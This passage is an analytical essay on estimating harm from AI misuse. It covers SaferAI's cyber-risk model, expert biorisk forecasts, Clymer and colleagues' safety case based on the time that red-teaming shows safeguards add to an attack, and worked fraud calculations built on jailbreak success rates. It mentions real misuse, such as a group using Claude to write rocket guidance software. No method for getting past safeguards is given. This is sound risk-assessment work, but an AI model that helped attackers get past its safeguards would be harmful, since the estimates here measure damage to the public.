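*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Juelich and three co-authors, Belfer Center, October 2026) imagines that such an attack has already happened and asks what led to it, including how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might have contributed. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack and describes two hypothetical scenarios.

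Writing predictions down in advance is useful because almost any attack will look foreseeable afterwards. If the first case matches the predictions, analysts will have some reason to trust the reasoning behind them, and if it doesn't, analysts will know what to revise. But even a case that fits all nine predictions can't validate a rate.

Including distributors also broadens the question beyond whether someone can jailbreak a leading chatbot. A future attacker could get a model through a reseller or download one with its safeguards removed. The developer's published attack success rate might then be accurate but irrelevant to the attack.

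The cases so far suggest that a first attack would be hard to classify. The attacker might well use several models, as Boko Haram and the dating-app studio did, and get most of the help from questions that look harmless. Part of the attempt could also fail for ordinary practical reasons. According to Anthropic, a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software test-fired a rocket. The test seems to have failed, since the group went back to Claude within hours to find out why.

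There may also be no single turning point. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", as extremists pick up features of everyday software. Small improvements in propaganda, planning and fundraising could then cause a good deal of harm without a single catastrophic attack.

To judge a first case, investigators would need the complete chat logs, including refusals, and a record of what else the attacker had read. They could then give the same tasks to people with a search engine or an older model and see how far they got. This small uplift trial, based on one real attack, would be the most direct way to answer the fourth question.

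## Combining the factors into an estimate

No trial or incident record covers every factor in the harm formula, so estimating the total means filling some gaps with judgement. The fullest attempt so far for hacking is SaferAI's December 2025 report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which estimates the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack with and without AI.

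### How SaferAI built its estimates

SaferAI first chose the nine scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, then keeping combinations that were realistic, common in past records and not too similar to each other. They range from invoice fraud by an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 to spying by one of the most capable states. SaferAI also kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the nine aren't representative of all cyberattacks.

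In the second step, SaferAI built the chain of events. It split each scenario into the four factors of the harm formula, then split the chance of success into stages from MITRE's catalogue, such as getting into a network, collecting data and encrypting files. An attack fails if any stage fails, so the overall chance of success is the product of each stage's chance of success, given that the stage before it succeeded.

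Third came a baseline without AI. The report gives a full example for one scenario, in which groups of about ten criminals attack firms with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data and encrypt it:

10 groups × 200 attacks each × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Most of the $0.8 million is the $650,000 cost of recovery. The other $165,000 is the average ransom across all victims, assuming that 30% pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000.

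In the fourth step, SaferAI linked each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The aim is to work out in advance what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve a given task, so that an analyst can look up a new model's score instead of starting again. Some of the links are weak. For example, SaferAI tied ransom size to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but accepted that ransoms may have little to do with either benchmark.

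In the fifth step, SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the numbers, and nine agreed. Each made about 50 estimates, one for every combination of ten factors and five tasks. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their differences and revised their answers. The process took so long that they covered only the scenario about ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, and one real expert checked the results for implausible values.

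Finally, SaferAI ran a simulation that picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many thousands of times gives a distribution of yearly damage instead of a single total.

### What the simulations found

With the best models of October 2025, expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs. Expected damage fell in the other two, which were spying by a leading state and ransomware against large firms.

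Those two falls may say more about the method than about AI. The simulated experts thought that the models of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and that lowers an average even when the most likely value doesn't fall. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI used a distribution with

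average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose, with invented figures, that the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 5 to 100, which gives an average of about 24. If a simulated expert's estimate with AI is most likely 11, with a range from 8 to 14, the average falls to 11. The calculation then more than halves the number of attackers, although the estimate was meant to show a slight increase.

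The same effect could have hidden some of the uplift in the other seven scenarios. For six of them, no human expert estimated the uplift.

In the one scenario with both kinds of expert, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying several low quantities together compounds the difference, and the increase in total damage estimated by the human experts was in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps only because one model played all five.

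*Scalable Delphi* (2026), a later and more optimistic paper on simulated expert panels, reports that their judgements match those of human experts and take minutes instead of months. But matching human experts is only useful if the experts are right, and nobody has measured most of these quantities to check.

Human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. One reason is that a probability can't go above 100%. If a stage of an attack already succeeds 80% of the time, two experts can't disagree much about how far AI will raise that rate. The number of attackers has no similar limit, so one expert might expect it to rise by a tenth and another might expect it to rise tenfold. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, and SaferAI thinks some of this was real uncertainty about what solving a hard puzzle implies for crime. A few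 answers may have been mistakes. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing.

The resulting ranges are very wide. For ransomware against small firms, the simulated experts' most likely total with October 2025 models was about $103 million a year, with a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. With a model that could solve every task in both benchmarks, it was $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. The $103 million is almost identical to the baseline of $102 million, but there could still be uplift because SaferAI measures it by comparing averages, and the average is well above the most likely value in a distribution with a long upper tail.

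SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, mainly because the method is new and most of the estimates come from simulated experts. It considers the numbers more useful for comparisons, such as finding which stage of an attack AI helps with most. The models also leave out any improvement in defences.

SaferAI assumed that every attacker had full access to the model's abilities, so its estimates leave out s, the chance of getting past the safeguards. This is the most important omission for an estimate of harm from jailbreaks. SaferAI notes that another multiplying factor could correct for it, but did not add one because attackers could still jailbreak leading models. Its results are therefore closer to the harm from a model without safeguards. If refused attackers go back to their old methods, an analyst can multiply the added damage by s. The estimates already allow for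 bad output, as uplift trials do, so the analyst doesn't need to multiply by q as well.

### Expert forecasts of an epidemic

Another approach is to ask people for the final probability directly, without building a chain. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of predicting world events. They asked for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how it would change under various conditions. The experts' median answers were as follows:

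| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the last two rows, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and the protective measures remove 0.85 of them, or about 89%. Better resistance to jailbreaks shouldn't get all the credit, because the last condition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* combined jailbreak protection with a ban on open weights for leading models and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to check their customers and orders. The DNA checks could have accounted for much of the drop, and they would work even against an attacker with a perfect jailbreak.

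These are also conditional forecasts, which aren't quite the same as estimates of cause and effect. If AI can match top virologists by early 2026, it is probably more capable in every other area too, and some of the extra 1.2 points may reflect those other capabilities.

One condition had already been met. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean that the experts' forecast should have been 1.5%, because if they had known how soon a model would pass the test, they might have considered passing it less dangerous.

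In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of the eight-week laboratory trial with novices, then surveyed 65 of them again after they learned it. Virologists knew the most about the work but were the least accurate. Their median forecast was that 40% of novices with models would complete the core tasks. The superforecasters' median was 16%, and the actual figure was 5.2%. The survey included only 17 virologists, so the gap between the groups could be partly chance.

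After learning the result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said their median estimate would be 0.7% if a future trial found that models raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%. So they thought a fivefold increase in novices' success rate would only roughly double the risk, presumably because laboratory skill is one obstacle among several and the definition includes accidental releases, which have little to do with novices.

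The survey approach is quick and can account for things that a chain of steps leaves out. But two people can give the same estimate of 0.3% for entirely different reasons, and a reader who disagrees has no specific step to dispute.

### From hours of red-teaming to residual risk

Clymer and colleagues present a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It includes a calculation of how much risk remains once safeguards are in place. The calculation is based on how much time the safeguards add to an attack and doesn't use an attack success rate.

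The attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer pays a team of testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long each answer takes. Testers who get caught keep their accounts so that the test isn't slowed down, and the developer adds the time it would take to get a new account. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1 by how close it comes to the unguarded model's answer, so an answer gets a low score if the jailbreak ruins its content.

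Experts then estimate how an attacker's chance of success grows with time, and how long attackers are willing to keep going. If an attacker with an unguarded model would reach a certain chance of success after t days, an attacker facing safeguards reaches it after t + e days, where e is the time spent getting past them. The added harm is

a × D × (average chance of success with the guarded model − average chance without a model)

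where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage per success, and the average is over how long attackers persist. (The paper's printed equation for the case without a model uses the unguarded model's success curve, which seems to be a misprint.)

For example, suppose there are ten attempts a year. An attacker who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success, and one who gives up early has none. The work takes 24 months without a model and 6 months with an unguarded one, and the safeguards add 12 months.

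| Situation | Time needed | Attackers who last that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 24 months | 5% | 0.05 |
| Unguarded model | 6 months | 40% | 0.40 |
| Guarded model | 18 months | 8% | 0.08 |

The unguarded model would add 0.35 successes a year, and the guarded one adds 0.03. The safeguards prevent most of the harm, even though a persistent attacker can always get past them and a test with unlimited time would have measured a jailbreak success rate of 100%.

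This estimate holds only if the delay stays at 12 months. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the delay may nearly disappear. Clymer and colleagues simulated such a case using example figures. The risk took three months to pass the developer's limit because attackers still needed time for the rest of the work, so a developer who could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would act in time.

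Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and acknowledge that some are false. For instance, they assume that the number of attempts is fixed and that a model affects risk only by saving time. A developer can set the figures so that errors tend to overstate the risk, although too much caution would produce constant false alarms. They call the calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The calculation seems best suited to long projects such as making a virus. They say the argument is hard to make where a few requests can cause serious harm. This applies to a scammer who needs one good email.

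### A fraud estimate with numbers

For fraud, the short formula from the first section is easier to use. All of the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 scammers make 50 attempts each per year, and a successful attempt costs the victim $1,000. A scammer gets past the safeguards 90% of the time (s), and the output is usable 60% of the time (q). The chance that an attempt succeeds is 1% without the model (P0) and 1.5% with usable help (P1). Then

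extra harm = 10,000 × 50 × $1,000 × 0.9 × 0.6 × (0.015 − 0.010) = $1.35 million a year

The scammers would have taken $5 million without the jailbroken model and $6.35 million with it, so the model adds $1.35 million in losses. Counting every successful jailbreak as a successful fraud would give an estimate of $450 million, more than 300 times too high.

Changing one figure at a time gives the following results:

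| Change | Extra harm a year |
|---|---|
| None | $1.35 million |
| Better safeguards halve s to 0.45 | $675,000 |
| Another available model raises P0 to 1.4% | $270,000 |
| Ten times as many attackers | $13.5 million |

In the third row, the jailbreak adds 80% less harm, but the public is worse off. The scammers are using the other model, which raises their total takings without the jailbroken model from $5 million to $7 million.

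The last row assumes that the additional 90,000 scammers would have been active anyway. If they took up fraud only because the model made it easy, the analyst has to compare total losses with and without the model. With it, 100,000 scammers would take $63.5 million, and without it, the original 10,000 would take $5 million. The extra harm is then $58.5 million, more than four times the figure in that row.

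### Reporting a range and finding what drives it

A single figure of $1.35 million hides how uncertain the inputs are. A better estimate gives a range for each factor, ideally one that the analyst is 90% confident contains the true value. Suppose the ranges are as follows, with each end the same multiple away from the middle value:

| Factor | Range | Extra harm at each end, with the rest unchanged |
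|---|---|---|
| Attackers (N) | 3,300 to 30,000 | $0.45 million to $4.05 million |
| Uplift (P1 − P0) | 0.17 to 1.5 points | $0.45 million to $4.05 million |
| Attempts each (A) | 25 to 100 | $0.68 million to $2.7 million |
| Damage per success (D) | $500 to $2,000 | $0.68 million to $2.7 million |
| Usable output (q) | 0.4 to 0.9 | $0.9 million to $2.03 million |
| Getting past safeguards (s) | 0.82 to 0.99 | $1.23 million to $1.49 million |

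Setting every factor to its low end gives about $23,000, and setting every factor to its high end gives about $80 million. That range is much too wide, because six independent errors would rarely all go the same way. A simulation like SaferAI's solves this by drawing values at random. For a product of factors like these, there is also a shortcut. If each factor could be off by a multiple of k in either direction, and the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the whole product could be off by a multiple of

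K = e^√[(ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + …]

The multiples here are 3, 3, 2, 2, 1.5 and 1.1, so K is about 6.6 and the 90% range is about $0.2 million to $8.9 million.

The same calculation shows which factor is worth more research. Learning the exact value of s would leave K at about 6.6, while learning the exact number of attackers would reduce it to 4.6. In this example, a good survey of scammers would improve the estimate much more than another jailbreak benchmark, which would add almost nothing. The result could be different for a well-guarded model, where s might be anywhere between 0.01 and 0.5.

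Expected harm is an average, which in a skewed range like this one is higher than the middle value. Here it is about $2.6 million, nearly twice the middle value of $1.35 million. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* suggests that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds some amount. In this example, the chance that the extra harm exceeds $10 million in a year is about 4%.

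Damage per success often has the longest tail. Pain and Romanosky (2026) report that the median loss from a cybersecurity breach is now nearly $3 million, while the worst tenth of incidents in 2024 averaged more than $28 million. If both figures describe the same set of incidents, the worst tenth contributes at least $2.8 million to the average loss, and the overall average must be at least about $4 million. Using the median for D would therefore understate the expected harm considerably.

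The shortcut also assumes that the errors are independent. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a risk modeller acknowledged that existing models make the same assumption. For example, attackers may attack more often once they realise that an attack pays well, but modelling this would mean asking experts for even more numbers. If the errors in N and in the uplift always went in the same direction, K would rise to 11.5, and the range would widen to between about $0.1 million and $15.5 million. A range that includes zero or negative uplift, as in the laboratory trial, needs a full simulation.

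### Checking the total against recorded losses

An estimate should also be consistent with what has already happened. SaferAI checked its ransomware baseline in two ways, one of which was to calculate what the criminals would earn. Each group of ten would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms a year, or $210,000 per person before costs, which is plausible for professional criminals.

SaferAI then compared the total with payments recorded by the company Chainalysis. SaferAI's ten groups have 100 members, out of perhaps 3,000 people who do this kind of work. If all 3,000 earned equally, ransoms would come to about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that Chainalysis reported for 2024.

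This check is useful, but it covers only ransoms, which make up about a fifth of the damage in SaferAI's baseline. The rest is recovery costs, which Chainalysis can't observe. The check could also miss two errors that cancel out, such as doubling the number of attacks and halving the success rate.

The fraud example does worse on the first of these tests. If 10,000 scammers took $5 million a year between them, each would earn $500. Hardly anyone could live on that, so either most of the 10,000 are dabblers or one of the figures is too low. An analyst might divide the scammers into a small professional group and a large casual one, and estimate each separately.

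Recorded losses are a much better test of the estimated total than of the part due to a jailbreak. In the example, the AI model raises losses by 27%, but losses from one kind of scam could easily change by that much between years for other reasons. The $1.35 million would also be too small to detect in national figures, at less than 0.03% of the nearly $4.9 billion in online fraud that older Americans reported for 2024. Very large predictions are easier to check. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses hardly change, someone should review the risk model.

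### Whether the numbers give false precision

Critics of such estimates object that multiplying guesses produces a number that looks like a measurement. A table in SaferAI's report, for example, gives the most likely yearly damage from one kind of attack as $103,297,672.4354, to a hundredth of a cent, even though the 90% range extends to $1.7 billion. Headlines tend to quote only one figure, and quoting only the first one here would badly mislead readers.

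SaferAI replies that specific numbers let experts find out where they disagree. The survey by Parry and colleagues supports this. Before the laboratory results came out, the middle half of their forecasters put the chance of a major outbreak between 0.005% and 1%. They could all have agreed that the risk was "low but serious" without noticing that some of their estimates were 200 times higher than others. Once they had seen the results and each other's forecasts, their estimates moved much closer together, though they may have converged on the wrong number.

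A similar argument took place over nuclear power. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one adviser to the first large American study of reactor accidents asked whether they dared to begin "till we really know how". Critics attacked the study when it came out in 1975, and the regulator partly rejected it in 1979. But because the study stated its assumptions, reviewers could criticise particular data and choices, which made later safety claims easier to audit. The comparison with AI is limited because engineers can test a pump thousands of times, but nobody can use repeated tests to find out how many people want to release a virus.

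The reply seems stronger than the objection only when the estimate comes with its ranges and assumptions. The precision an analyst needs also depends on the decision. Suppose a new safeguard would prevent all the extra fraud in the example and cost $20 million a year. The average extra harm is $2.6 million, and even the top of the range is $8.9 million, so the safeguard isn't worth its cost for this fraud alone, even with rough inputs. If it cost $2 million, the answer would depend on the number of attackers and the uplift, and the analyst would need better evidence about both before recommending anything.
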